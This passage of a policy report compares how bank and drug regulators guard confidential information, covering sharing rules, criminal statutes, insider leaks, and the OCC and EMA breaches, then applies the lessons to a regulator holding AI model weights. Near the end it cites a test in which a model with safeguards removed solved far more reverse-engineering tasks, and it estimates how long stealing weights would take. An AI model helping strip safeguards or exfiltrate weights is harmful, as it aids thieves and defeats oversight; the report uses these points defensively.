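Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, and her co-authors want the FDA to adopt the European procedure for redactions. A company would identify the exact lines it wanted removed and explain why each was secret (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). This would meet the petition's main request and still let the FDA publish. It would also take more work, and Gottlieb had already thought redaction too expensive.

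### Protection in a regulation and in a statute

The secrecy of an unapproved application rested largely on the FDA's regulations. The agency began publishing letters without amending those regulations and announced the change in a press release. A regulation binds the agency that wrote it, but if the agency ignores it, a company may have to sue.

The company also has to sue early, because a court cannot make published information secret again. The FDA's notice procedure under section 20.61 helps when an outsider requests a record, but it did not help Capricor, because the FDA published the letter on its own initiative. Dickos and Butler also point out that a company that sues to hide the existence of its application may reveal it by suing.

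The FDA can also lawfully change its regulations. It would have to publish a proposal and consider comments, so companies would have time to object, but they could not veto the change. A company might argue that applying the new rule to an old application was a taking. *Monsanto* would not settle that claim, because the promise in that case was made in a statute rather than a regulation.

A statute gives stronger protection than an agency's own regulation because the agency cannot repeal it. The FDA's planned rule would still require the agency to remove trade secrets, which both the Trade Secrets Act and the main federal drug law protect. Under *Chrysler*, the FDA could not issue a regulation allowing their release unless Congress had given it that power. A drug's formula is therefore much safer from a change of policy than the fact that a company has applied to sell the drug.

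Congress can still change a statute, as it did for pesticides in 1978. If the old law had explicitly promised secrecy, the government might have to compensate companies that had relied on that promise. An AI developer would therefore be better off if the promise of confidentiality were in the statute requiring it to hand over its weights, rather than in the regulator's own rules. The developer would also need a right to advance notice of any release, because a lawsuit filed after publication could win it money but not make the weights secret again.

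## Who else may receive the information, and what happens to people who misuse it?

A regulator can keep a company's secret from the public and still pass it to other officials. A bank's examination report may lawfully reach a second bank agency, a prosecutor, a congressional committee or a supervisor abroad. The company then has to worry that its information will be used for a new purpose, as well as that it will leak. For example, examiners may have collected a record to judge whether a bank was sound, and a prosecutor may want to use it to convict one of the bank's managers.

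### Other bank agencies and prosecutors

Under its August 2026 proposal, the OCC could give CSI to any federal, state, tribal or foreign government agency unless a law forbade it. The OCC would only have to decide that the disclosure might be necessary or appropriate, and the proposal does not limit these disclosures to a particular purpose. Banks would have less freedom to share CSI. For example, a bank could give it to the FDIC only if the FDIC had demanded it for one of three kinds of work, such as dealing with a bank's failure.

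The OCC would keep control by attaching conditions that it describes as travelling with the information. Suppose it sent an examination report to a state bank supervisor on condition that anyone who used the report in court kept it under seal. If the supervisor lawfully passed the report to the state's attorney general, the condition would also bind the attorney general, who had never agreed to it. Findings copied into a state document would still be CSI and remain restricted. The main exception is a federal court order that the OCC had a chance to oppose.

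The OCC can punish a bank that breaks one of these conditions, but the conditions are harder to enforce against the Department of Justice or a state attorney general, which the OCC does not supervise. If an agency is careless with the information, the OCC's most practical response would probably be to stop sharing with it.

Sharing with prosecutors matters to banks because a prosecutor who receives records from an examiner can skip the usual subpoena or warrant. The Right to Financial Privacy Act restricts the transfer of some customers' records between agencies, but it doesn't protect the bank. The limit is clearer for merger reviews, where the U.S. Code gives the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission access to the bank agency data they consider necessary for an antitrust review and requires them to keep it confidential.

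### Showing a regulator what the lawyers wrote

Bank examiners can read advice a bank received from its own lawyers. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* notes that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's in-house lawyers and examine their records, while attorney-client privilege usually limits interviews by securities regulators and prosecutors.

Most courts hold that a company that shows privileged legal advice to the government gives up the privilege against everyone, and K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals decision that took this view. Section 1828(x) of title 12 makes an exception for banking, under which anyone who gives information to a federal bank agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority as part of supervision keeps the privilege against everybody else.

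For example, a bank's lawyer might write a memo warning that a lending programme probably breaks consumer law, and the bank might show it to an OCC examiner. If borrowers later sue, they cannot argue that the bank lost its privilege by showing the memo to the OCC. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that, under a companion provision, section 1821(t), the privilege is also not waived if the OCC passes the memo to another federal agency.

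Section 1828(x) does not restrict how the OCC uses the memo, so the OCC could use it to decide where to look next or to support an enforcement action against the bank. The section also covers only bank regulators. An AI developer that gave its regulator a lawyer's report on a safety incident could therefore lose the privilege in later lawsuits, unless Congress passed a similar rule. Such a rule would protect the paperwork about a model but not its weights, because weights are not legal advice.

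### What the FDA may pass on

The FDA can share most of its confidential records with other federal departments under a written agreement, but it handles manufacturing secrets more strictly. Section 331(j) of title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to reveal a trade-secret method or process learned under the main parts of the drug law, except to the health department and its staff or to a court hearing a case under that law. The FDA could not send Larkfield's production method to the military just because the military wanted to make the drug itself. This restricts the use of information for new purposes more firmly than anything in the OCC's proposal.

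Congress can see much more, because the FDA must give it any record that the chair of a committee or subcommittee requests for committee business, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with State and local government officials* (2015) and the neighbouring rules. A member of Congress who asks for personal use, or on behalf of a voter, has the same rights as the general public. The rule does not require the committee to sign a confidentiality commitment or to say how it will use the record. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they do as legislators, so a company has to trust the committee's judgement.

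State officials normally count as members of the public unless the FDA has formally commissioned them. Before the FDA can share confidential commercial information with uncommissioned officials, their agency must explain in writing its legal power to keep the information from the public. The agency must also promise in writing not to disclose the information without written permission from the company or written confirmation from the FDA that it is no longer confidential.

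The FDA must also find either that the company has agreed or that giving the state the information would serve public health, for instance because the state can act against a dangerous product faster than the FDA can. A state may therefore use the information in its own enforcement, which the company may not have expected when it applied to sell a drug. The written promise restricts disclosure but does not mention use.

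The rules for foreign officials, as reproduced by FindLaw, are nearly identical, but they do not list the state's ability to act faster as a reason for sharing information. Under both sets of rules, the FDA generally does not share manufacturing trade secrets unless the company expressly agrees in writing. As an exception, visiting scientists taking part in a joint review or long-term training may see trade secrets on the FDA's premises if their work requires it, but the FDA keeps physical control of the secrets. The scientists must sign a confidentiality commitment and declare that they have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry.

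This exception lets governments cooperate through in-place review, so a foreign scientist can help judge a process without taking the file away. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to let foreign evaluators test a model without sending its weights abroad.

### Trade secrets across the Atlantic

A later law allows the FDA to share some trade secrets with foreign governments that it has certified as able to protect them. The FDA certified the European Medicines Agency and the European Commission's health department in 2017. In a commitment the FDA published, they promised to use trade secrets about drug factory inspections "only for civil, administrative regulatory purposes". So a European regulator could rely on an FDA report about Larkfield's factory to decide whether to inspect it, but could not use the trade secrets in that report for a criminal case.

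The commitment on disclosure is less firm. If someone requests the information, the European bodies promise to rely in good faith on any suitable exception to disclosure in EU law, but EU courts decide how far those exceptions reach. They also promise to tell the FDA if a court or parliament demands the information, unless doing so would harm the inquiry. The text creates no legal obligations, so neither the FDA nor Larkfield could sue over a breach.

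Passing the information to individual EU countries requires further agreements. The FDA had to sign one with each country before it could share unredacted inspection reports there (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). This is slow, but it keeps one institution's promise from giving more than two dozen governments access to the files.

Bank supervisors work under a looser rule. According to OpenJurist's *12 USC 3109*, a US bank agency may share information with a foreign supervisor if it considers this appropriate and not harmful to US interests. "To the extent necessary", it must first get the foreign supervisor's promise to keep the information confidential as far as the foreign country's law allows. The provision does not limit the foreign supervisor to using the information for its original purpose, but the US agency can ask for that limit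 in the agreement.

US agencies receive confidential information from foreign supervisors in return. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, nobody can force a US bank agency to release this information if the foreign supervisor has stated in writing, and in good faith, that its own law forbids publication. The protection does not apply to requests from authorized congressional committees, or to court orders in cases brought by the US government.

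### When a foreign regulator leaks

The FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) sets out the procedure for leaks by foreign partners. The partner must report a suspected or confirmed breach within one day of discovering it. FDA staff then decide whether to stop sharing information while they investigate. They ask the partner to contact the recipients and get written confirmation that they have destroyed or returned every copy. If the FDA doubts that the partner can protect information in future, it may propose ending the arrangement.

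The company that owns the secret learns of the leak, usually from the foreign regulator. But the procedure advises that regulator not to identify the employee responsible or the people who received the information. If the company asks for those names, FDA staff must consult their lawyers and investigators. Withholding the names may protect an investigation, but without them the company can't sue the recipient or judge how much damage to expect. A drug maker, for example, would want to know immediately if its process had reached a direct competitor.

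A written confirmation of destruction would be as hard for the FDA to check as one from a bank's supplier would be for the OCC. Ending the partnership would not recover the secret, though it might make other governments more careful.

### The criminal statutes

Several federal criminal laws punish officials who misuse a company's information, but each has gaps. The Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, mainly binds officers and employees of the United States and its agencies, along with a few narrower groups such as private-sector employees on assignment to an agency. It does not cover ordinary contractors, so an AI regulator that hired an outside company to test models would need to bind that company's staff in some other way.

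The Act also describes the offender as "being" an officer or employee, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers someone who resigns before disclosing information. According to Combs Waterkotte, a law firm that reproduces the statute, the maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and a convicted official also loses their job.

A separate statute makes it a crime for bank examiners to disclose the names of borrowers or the collateral for their loans (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1906*). An examiner of Bank of Anytown, the FDIC's fictional example, could break this law by naming Amhill Tool & Die as a borrower. Prosecuting an examiner who revealed only the bank's rating of 3 would require another statute.

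| Statute | Whom it binds | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Mainly federal employees | Unauthorized disclosure of business secrets | Most contractors, and secret personal use without disclosure |
| Bank examination statute (18 U.S.C. 1906) | Examiners and some congressional auditors | Disclosure of borrowers' names and collateral | Ratings and criticisms of the bank |
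| Drug trade secrets (21 U.S.C. 331(j)) | Any person | Disclosure, or use for personal advantage, of secret methods and processes | Other valuable news, such as a coming approval |
| Theft of government property (18 U.S.C. 641) | Any person | Stealing or misusing government records and things of value | Information that has value to the government only as a regulator |

Section 331(j) comes closest to what a drug company would want, because it forbids using a secret as well as revealing it. A former FDA reviewer who built a business on Larkfield's process could violate the section without disclosing the process to anyone. Section 641 carries the heaviest sentence of the four, up to 10 years in prison when the property is worth more than $1,000. A court has narrowed Section 641, though its wording seems broad enough to cover almost any leak from a government office.

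### Why *Blaszczak* weakened the property theory

David Blaszczak was a consultant who had once worked for the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Contacts inside the agency told him about planned changes to what it would pay for treatments. He passed the information to hedge fund employees, whose fund bet on the shares of affected companies. In 2018 a jury convicted Blaszczak and others of crimes including fraud and the misuse of government property under section 641.

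Those convictions depended on treating the agency's plans as property or as a "thing of value". In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), officials had closed traffic lanes near a New Jersey bridge to punish a mayor. The Supreme Court held that interfering with a regulatory decision is not the same as taking the government's property. The Justice Department then changed its position in Blaszczak's case. According to the OCC, it told the court that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value in the government's hands.

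The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, threw out the fraud and section 641 convictions in December 2022. Medicare's plan was worth a great deal to a hedge fund, but the agency did not intend to sell it and had only a regulatory interest in it. A bank's examination rating is similar, because the OCC does not sell ratings and so loses confidentiality but no income when someone leaks one.

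The ruling helps explain why the OCC wants to drop the reference to section 641 from its rules, bulletins and examination reports. The agency also notes that the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it thinks the threat of prosecution has deterred banks from sharing information even when the law allows it.

Leaks would still be illegal if the OCC deleted the reference to criminal penalties. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, though it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*, by the law firm Sidley, adds that civil enforcement and insider trading laws would remain. Sidley also expects that banks will need to be more vigilant, because the proposal relies heavily on their contracts with recipients.

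It is unclear how this reasoning would apply to model weights. Unlike a bank rating, they have an obvious market value, but that value belongs to the developer, and a regulator would hold the weights only to do its job. A defendant could argue that they had no economic value in the government's hands. Prosecutors would do better to use the Economic Espionage Act, which punishes stealing a trade secret from its owner, because they could then treat the developer as the victim.

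### From the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

Prosecutors did use section 641 in the best-known leak of bank examination material. Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he had helped supervise banks, and joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him confidential documents, and Bansal used them to advise Goldman's clients. That September, a senior banker at Goldman saw that one document was confidential and alerted the compliance staff. Goldman dismissed Bansal and told the regulators.

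Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and another $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. It also agreed to a three-year pause on new consulting work that would require confidential information from the New York regulator. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property. A judge sentenced them to probation, community service and fines of a few thousand dollars, but no prison time.

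The company's penalty was heavier than the individuals', which gives banks more reason than officials to be careful. A bank that might pay $86.3 million has an incentive to train its staff and question where a document came from. An official who shares information as a favour to a friend risks his career, because the Federal Reserve can ban people from banking, but he probably doesn't risk a long prison sentence. *Blaszczak* has made even a short sentence harder to obtain, because it binds the federal courts in Manhattan, where both men pleaded guilty.

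Misuse can also go unnoticed for years. The Federal Reserve's investigation found that Goldman staff had been using confidential supervisory information in presentations to clients and prospective clients since at least 2012, two years before Bansal arrived.

### When officials join the industry

Bansal's move was legal, but New York's regulator found that Goldman had let him work on matters for a bank he used to supervise, even though the New York Fed had told him to stay away from those matters for a time.

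Under federal law (12 U.S.C. § 1820(k)), an examiner who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency may not take paid work from that bank or its parent company for a year after leaving. An examiner who breaks the rule faces a ban from the industry, a fine or both. The law is mainly meant to stop examiners from going easy on a bank in the hope of a job there.

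This restriction does much less to protect the bank's secrets, because an examiner who has spent years inside one bank can join its closest rival the next day. The duty of confidentiality continues, and the OCC's rules explicitly cover former employees, but the new employer still gains the examiner's knowledge of how such a bank works.

FDA reviewers face no equivalent one-year ban on joining a company whose drugs they reviewed. The general federal law on former officials, section 207 of title 18, permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, such as one drug's application, but generally allows them to advise a company behind the scenes. Longer or wider bans would protect secrets better but make it harder to recruit experts who expect to return to industry.

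This conflict would be acute for an AI regulator because only a few companies build the most advanced models. An evaluator who had studied one developer's weights would be most useful to that developer's direct competitors, and a ban modelled on section 1820(k) would allow the evaluator to go to work for them.

### The chemist who traded on approvals

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA, could look up the progress of drug applications in an internal database. For several years, while still working there, he used accounts in other people's names to trade drug companies' shares before the FDA's decisions became public. In one case he bought shares in Clinical Data, a small company, shortly before the FDA approved its antidepressant in January 2011.

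His profits and avoided losses came to about $3.7 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2011 to securities fraud and to making false statements by leaving the accounts out of the financial disclosure forms his job required. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, and he had to forfeit the money.

Trade secret laws would have been of little use against Liang. An approval decision is not a secret method or process, so section 331(j) did not cover it, and he had mostly used the information himself without disclosing it. Securities law applied because he traded shares. It would not help against an official who copied an unlisted company's model to run it.

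Trading also made him easier to catch. Brokers had records of every purchase, and investigators could compare those records with his searches of the FDA's database. The investigators then installed software on his work computer that captured images of his screen. But he traded for years before his arrest in March 2011, even though the records existed throughout. His long sentence may have deterred other officials, but his conduct suggests that a person who does not expect to be caught gives little thought to the penalty.

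### Eight thousand alerts and no action

The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog found in July 2026 that the Board of Governors in Washington, which leads the Federal Reserve System, was poorly prepared to catch people like Liang. Its report, *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026), describes an employee, now retired, who in 2017 began sharing sensitive documents on interest-rate policy and other subjects with Chinese security and intelligence operatives.

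In another case, an employee told the Board in 2022 that they planned to leave. The information technology division then found that the employee had set off more than 8,000 automatic alerts and uploaded 45 gigabytes of data to an insecure cloud service in a little over a month. The activity continued after the division raised concerns, and the employee also emailed files to recipients in China. Several divisions met to discuss the activity but took no action, because the employee's own division decided it was routine work.

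That division may have been right, since the watchdog does not say that the employee committed a crime. But the Board never convened the senior group that handles serious incidents, which includes the inspector general, so nobody with law enforcement powers examined the evidence in time. The software had worked, and the mistake was letting the employee's own managers settle the question. Forty-five gigabytes could hold a model with about 22 billion weights at two bytes each, which is smaller than the most advanced models but large enough to be useful.

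The Board split responsibility for insider threats among four programmes, none with its own budget. The programme for confidential supervisory information had one full-time employee. About 56% of the Board's workforce was eligible to see such information, yet only the 12% with security clearances had to report personal foreign travel. The programmes shared little with the regional Reserve Banks. After one employee left the Board under serious suspicion, two Reserve Banks considered that person for jobs and a third hosted a presentation of their research.

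Wide access makes these problems worse. American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* reported that an earlier audit found some users could open more sensitive information than their examination assignments seemed to justify. The Federal Reserve OIG recommended a Board-wide strategy for insider threats to unclassified information in 2016, and the Board had still not carried it out 10 years later. The Board has now accepted all nine new recommendations and plans to set up a central team by the end of 2026. Another federal financial regulator, which the OIG does not name, already has one.

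Investigators learned of the Goldman leak because a colleague spoke up, and in Liang's case they had share trades to trace. An examiner who tells a friend at a rival bank what to copy may leave neither kind of evidence. The known cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officials misuse secrets, and they probably over-represent people who were careless or greedy. If the Federal Reserve's new team reports more incidents in 2027, more employees could be leaking, or it could be only that someone has started to follow up the alerts.

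## What happens when the regulator is hacked?

A dishonest employee can usually copy only what their own account can open, but a hacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to read many people's files at once. A hacker did this at the OCC, and some of the largest American banks responded by restricting what they sent the agency electronically. The breach also strengthened the case for letting examiners read a bank's most sensitive files without taking copies.

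### The OCC's mailboxes

On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team warned the OCC about unusual activity in its email system. A service account, which normally runs automatic tasks, was opening staff mailboxes. It had an administrator's privileges, and whoever was using it had logged in through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The next day the OCC confirmed that the activity was unauthorized, disabled the account and reported the breach to the government's cybersecurity agency. The OCC (2025) described these events in a letter to bank chief executives two months later. It added that two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, had found no sign that the intruder had moved into its other systems.

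The public learned little at first. In a five-sentence notice on 26 February, the OCC (2025) mentioned a "limited number of affected email accounts" and reported no indication of any impact on the financial sector. The agency changed its assessment as its staff read the compromised messages. On 7 April it classified the breach as a major incident, which the law required it to report to Congress, and it did so the next day. The OCC (2025) then announced that the intruder had reached "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition that examiners used. Rodney Hood, the agency's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

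These public statements do not give the number of mailboxes or emails, or the date the intrusion began. In Bloomberg's *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, Murphy and Bleiberg (2025) reported that the hackers had access to about 103 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 until the OCC shut them out about 21 months later. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. The reporters relied on two unnamed people and a draft of the OCC's letter to Congress. The figures are fairly credible because the draft came from the agency, although the final letter may have differed.

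The hackers' identity and purpose are less clear. In April 2025, CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident* reported that the government had not attributed the breach to any group or country. A few months earlier, Chinese state hackers had broken into the Treasury Department, which includes the OCC, but Murphy and Bleiberg's sources did not know whether the two intrusions were connected.

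### Banks restrict their transfers

*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in mid-April that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had paused electronic sharing with the OCC. Banking Dive cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had done the same, but The Paypers reported that it was sending information through channels it considered more secure. Citigroup made no change. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup did not send classified information by email anyway. The bank was also under an OCC enforcement order, which may have made it reluctant to restrict the agency's access.

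According to Robertson and colleagues, banks regularly gave the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their computer systems and the contents of national security letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. The OCC had not told the banks whether the hackers had seen any of this. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would help a criminal break into a bank, whereas a low examination rating would mainly embarrass the bank or alarm its depositors.

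Many banks first heard about the breach from the press in April, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sagalow (2025). In a June letter to the Treasury Secretary, SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), four trade associations complained about the delay. They pointed out that the agencies give banks 36 hours to report a computer security incident. They also described confusion inside the OCC, where some examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive files through the usual channels after many firms had disconnected.

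The associations asked agencies to meet the security standards they expect of banks, let firms keep sensitive files on their own systems, warn firms about breaches sooner, and combine overlapping examinations. They reported that a firm typically received 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which repeated requests from other agencies. Removing the duplicates looks like the easiest of these changes to defend, because it would leave fewer copies of firms' information to steal without hiding anything from examiners.

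Where the agencies store information also matters. Lisa Sotto, a privacy lawyer, told Sagalow that she would have hoped the OCC knew to move some information from its email to a more secure archive. She conceded that this is extremely difficult when people communicate so much by email. In response to the news, the FDIC confirmed that it mainly uses a secure email portal to correspond with banks. A portal should be safer than an ordinary mailbox, but the regulator still has a copy.

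### Stolen vaccine files, rearranged for publication

Hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020, while it was evaluating the first COVID-19 vaccines, and some of what they took later appeared on the internet. In December that year, the German company BioNTech announced that the hackers had accessed documents about the vaccine it had developed with Pfizer, but that nobody had breached either company's systems in connection with the incident (Mezher, 2020, *EMA hit by cyberattack, Pfizer-BioNTech documents accessed*). The companies lost control of their documents through a copy they had to give the regulator.

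The EMA found that the intruders had entered only one computer application and had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. It contacted the companies whose documents they had opened.

In January 2021 the EMA confirmed that the leaked material included internal emails from November about the evaluation of the vaccines. It said that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it. The EMA later clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, assembled screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. The agency thought this could undermine trust in vaccines.

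Even an unaltered email can mislead people who see it alone. *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of vaccine research, describes one that reached the medical journal BMJ. In it, reviewers raised concerns that the proportion of intact RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, had fallen from around 78% in the clinical trial batches to 55% in the proposed commercial batches. The EMA answered that the vaccine's quality was "sufficiently consistent and acceptable", but someone who read only the email would not have learned this.

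The EMA could at least refer people to the scientific assessments it publishes for every vaccine it recommends. A bank supervisor would find it harder to answer a misleading selection of emails about a bank's solvency, because its assessments are normally secret. It could release the full examination report, which would expose more of the bank's secrets, or ask depositors to trust it while they were deciding whether to withdraw their money.

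The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, citing sources close to the investigation, reported that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were behind the attacks on the EMA (Reuters, 2021).

### What the bank agencies promised in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued their joint statement on highly sensitive information. Under it, examiners will tell a bank at the start of an examination that it may nominate files for special handling. The agencies' examples include network diagrams, penetration tests, succession plans and technical details of specific weaknesses in a bank's computer controls.

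Suppose an examiner asks for the results of a penetration test in which the testers got into a bank's payment system, and the bank replies that the file is highly sensitive. The examiner discusses this with the bank's managers and decides whether they are right. If they are, the examiner might read the results at the bank or view them directly on its systems. The bank might instead supply a redacted version or a summary, or the agency might limit how the file is sent and who can open it. A bank that disagrees with the examiner can raise its concern with its main federal regulator.

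The agencies keep their access to the information, but examiners who later want a copy for the agency's records must first get approval from their superiors. The examiners may accept a redacted or summarized version if that meets the legal requirements.

The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* praised the agencies for "making clear that banks can maintain control of highly sensitive data". This overstates what the agencies promised, because examiners choose the method and the guidance gives banks no enforceable right.

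The agencies' list of examples also fits the OCC breach imperfectly. The examples concern computer security and succession planning, but the OCC reported that the hackers had reached information about banks' financial condition. The list is not exhaustive, so a bank could nominate other files. However, in-place review protects a bank's original files much better than it protects what examiners write about them, because a hacker who gets into the examiners' mailboxes can still read their emails and reports.

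The agencies also promised to warn banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts this promise with the binding rule that sets a 36-hour deadline for banks. The starting point matters more than the number of hours, because an agency's 72 hours begin only when it has a reasonable basis to believe that a breach has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. Legal considerations may delay the warning further.

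In 2025 that second step was the slow one. Two months after shutting out the hackers, the OCC was still working through the compromised messages and had not determined whether it needed to alert any particular bank, according to Robertson and colleagues' sources. The new promise might not have produced an earlier warning. As a partial remedy, the OCC offered in its April letter to give all banks the email domains that appeared in the compromised material, so that each could check what it had sent. An agency could probably do this within days, because it would need only the addresses, not the contents of the messages.

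### What the industry would keep from examiners

Later in July, nine trade associations published their own framework for sharing sensitive files. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* presents it as a complement to the agencies' statement. The framework describes three methods, and the associations prefer that most sensitive material stay under the firm's control.

| Method | What examiners can do | What the regulator keeps | Main risk |
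|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer, by portal, email or on paper | Search the file, analyse it and return to it later | A full copy | Someone steals or leaks the regulator's copy |
| Firm-controlled access, through the firm's software, a shared screen or a visit | Read the file, often without being able to copy or print it | Its own notes | The firm restricts access or later changes the file |
| Oral briefing | Listen and ask questions | Its own notes | The firm leaves something out, and examiners have no document to check |

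Firms can combine these methods. For example, a bank might let examiners view a complete set of records on its premises and send them only a sample. When a bank transfers a file, the framework recommends a written agreement about where the regulator will store the file, who may open it, how long the regulator will keep it and how the regulator will dispose of it. Such an agreement would give banks some of the protection the OCC wants for its own confidential information when banks share it with outside companies.

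The associations also think some files should not leave the bank at all, including penetration test results, detailed network diagrams and the locations of data centres. An appendix limits this advice to files whose misuse would pose significant operational risks, though that describes most penetration test results. The associations would also withhold succession plans, because they think the harm from a leak outweighs any examiner's need to see them. They report that some institutions already decline to provide certain files.

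The agencies' statement, by contrast, lists penetration test results and succession plans as material that examiners may need to review with extra care, but it does not exempt that material from review. The agencies have the better argument, because a bank with poor security has a reason to make it sound better than it is, and an examiner who never sees the test results has to take the bank's word for them. If the examiner reads them at the bank and takes no copy, a later breach of the regulator's systems can expose only the examiner's notes.

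The associations suggest that such details are often outside an examiner's job, which is to look for material risks such as changes in interest rates. But a weakness that let someone shut down a bank's payments would also be a material risk. Robertson and colleagues note that in late 2023, a cyberattack on the American unit of Industrial & Commercial Bank of China stopped it from clearing large numbers of trades. Keeping a file only at the bank removes one place where a hacker might find it, but banks can be hacked too.

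### What a supervisor loses without its own copy

The 2025 pause showed how much electronic supervision depends on banks' cooperation. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that he sympathised with the banks' security concerns but that their restrictions were a sign of "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, defended the banks, telling Sagalow that they also owe confidentiality to other parties.

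Weber's description seems too strong, because the OCC reported that its on-site examiners still had the information they needed. The episode is some evidence for in-place review, which kept working when the banks no longer trusted the OCC's email. But small banks have no resident examiners, so if they paused electronic sharing, the supervisor could have little current information about them.

A file can also be harder to analyse when examiners read it under the bank's control. The framework recommends screenshots instead of spreadsheets because they make data harder to extract, but examiners often need to extract it. The examiners of the fictional Bank of Anytown might have missed the shortfall in its loan reserves if the bank had chosen a sample of its healthiest loans or supplied only a summary. A supervisor can reduce this risk by choosing the sample itself and running its calculations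 on the bank's computers, provided it can check the software it uses there.

When examiners read documents on the bank's own software, the bank can record which pages they open. Those records would help investigators trace a leak, but managers could also use them to infer what an examiner suspects. A regulator with its own copy of the documents can investigate a suspicion without alerting anyone at the bank.

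Keeping a copy matters most when people later disagree about what happened. The Federal Reserve could publish its records on Silicon Valley Bank because it had kept them. If supervisors had read the bank's documents on a screen and taken only notes, a later investigator would have had to ask the failed bank's successors for the originals, and some might have been deleted under a routine policy.

The joint statement addresses this problem by letting examiners take a copy, but they have to recognise at the time that they will need one. It does not require a bank to preserve a file that examiners have viewed without copying. The agencies could add that requirement and record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If the bank later produced a different version, the codes would not match. The agencies could store the fingerprint safely, since nobody could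 reconstruct a network diagram from it. But a fingerprint could not restore a file the bank had deleted, so the agencies would still need a full copy of anything they expected to use as evidence.

Examiners who suspect misconduct also need to act quickly. If approval to copy a record takes a week and the bank has noticed their interest, a dishonest manager could change the original during that time.

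## How do model weights differ from examination reports and drug files?

Bank and drug regulators developed their safeguards mainly for documents, which are useful because people read them. Model weights are the working part of a product, so some of those safeguards work poorly for weights. However, many of the differences between weights and documents are matters of degree.

| Property | Bank examination report | Drug manufacturing file | Model weights |
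|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief can do with it | Act on the information, for example by withdrawing deposits | Make the drug, given a suitable factory | Run and alter the model on rented computers |
| Typical size | Megabytes | Megabytes to gigabytes | Up to a terabyte or more for the largest models |
| Whether part of it is useful | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Effect of age | Goes stale within years | Can stay valuable for decades | Loses commercial value quickly but may stay dangerous |
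| Who suffers most from a leak | The bank and its customers | The manufacturer | The developer, and possibly strangers |
| Use to the government itself | Little beyond supervision and enforcement | Some, if it can make the drug | Almost anything the model can do |

### From a stolen file to a working model

Someone who stole the production method of Larkfield, the invented chemical company, would still need equipment, raw materials, trained staff and the FDA's approval to sell the drug legally. Someone who stole model weights would need little of this. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, explains that weights hold the result of the whole investment in a model in a compact form that computers can run. A competitor could offer the stolen model to customers at almost no extra cost. The thief could run it on rented chips, as developers themselves do.

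The gap between model weights and some bank records is narrower, because a penetration test result may give a hacker a ready-made way into a bank. Running a very large model also takes a group of expensive chips and someone who can set them up, so an amateur might get little from the weights alone. But renting computers to run a model is much easier than building a factory to make a drug.

A thief can also try to remove the model's safeguards. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi et al., 2026) describes a test in which models had to figure out how unfamiliar programs worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9% of the tasks with its safeguards on, partly because it refused some of them. Without safeguards, it solved 88% at the first attempt. So for some purposes, a thief could have a more capable tool than the developer's paying customers have.

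### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one billion bits per second would need about 2.2 hours to send it. The same connection would send a one-megabyte examination report in less than a hundredth of a second.

Because model weights are such a large file, an agency can give its staff more time to notice a theft by limiting outgoing traffic. At a limit of one million bits per second, a thief could send a one-megabyte report in eight seconds but would need about 93 days to send one terabyte of weights.

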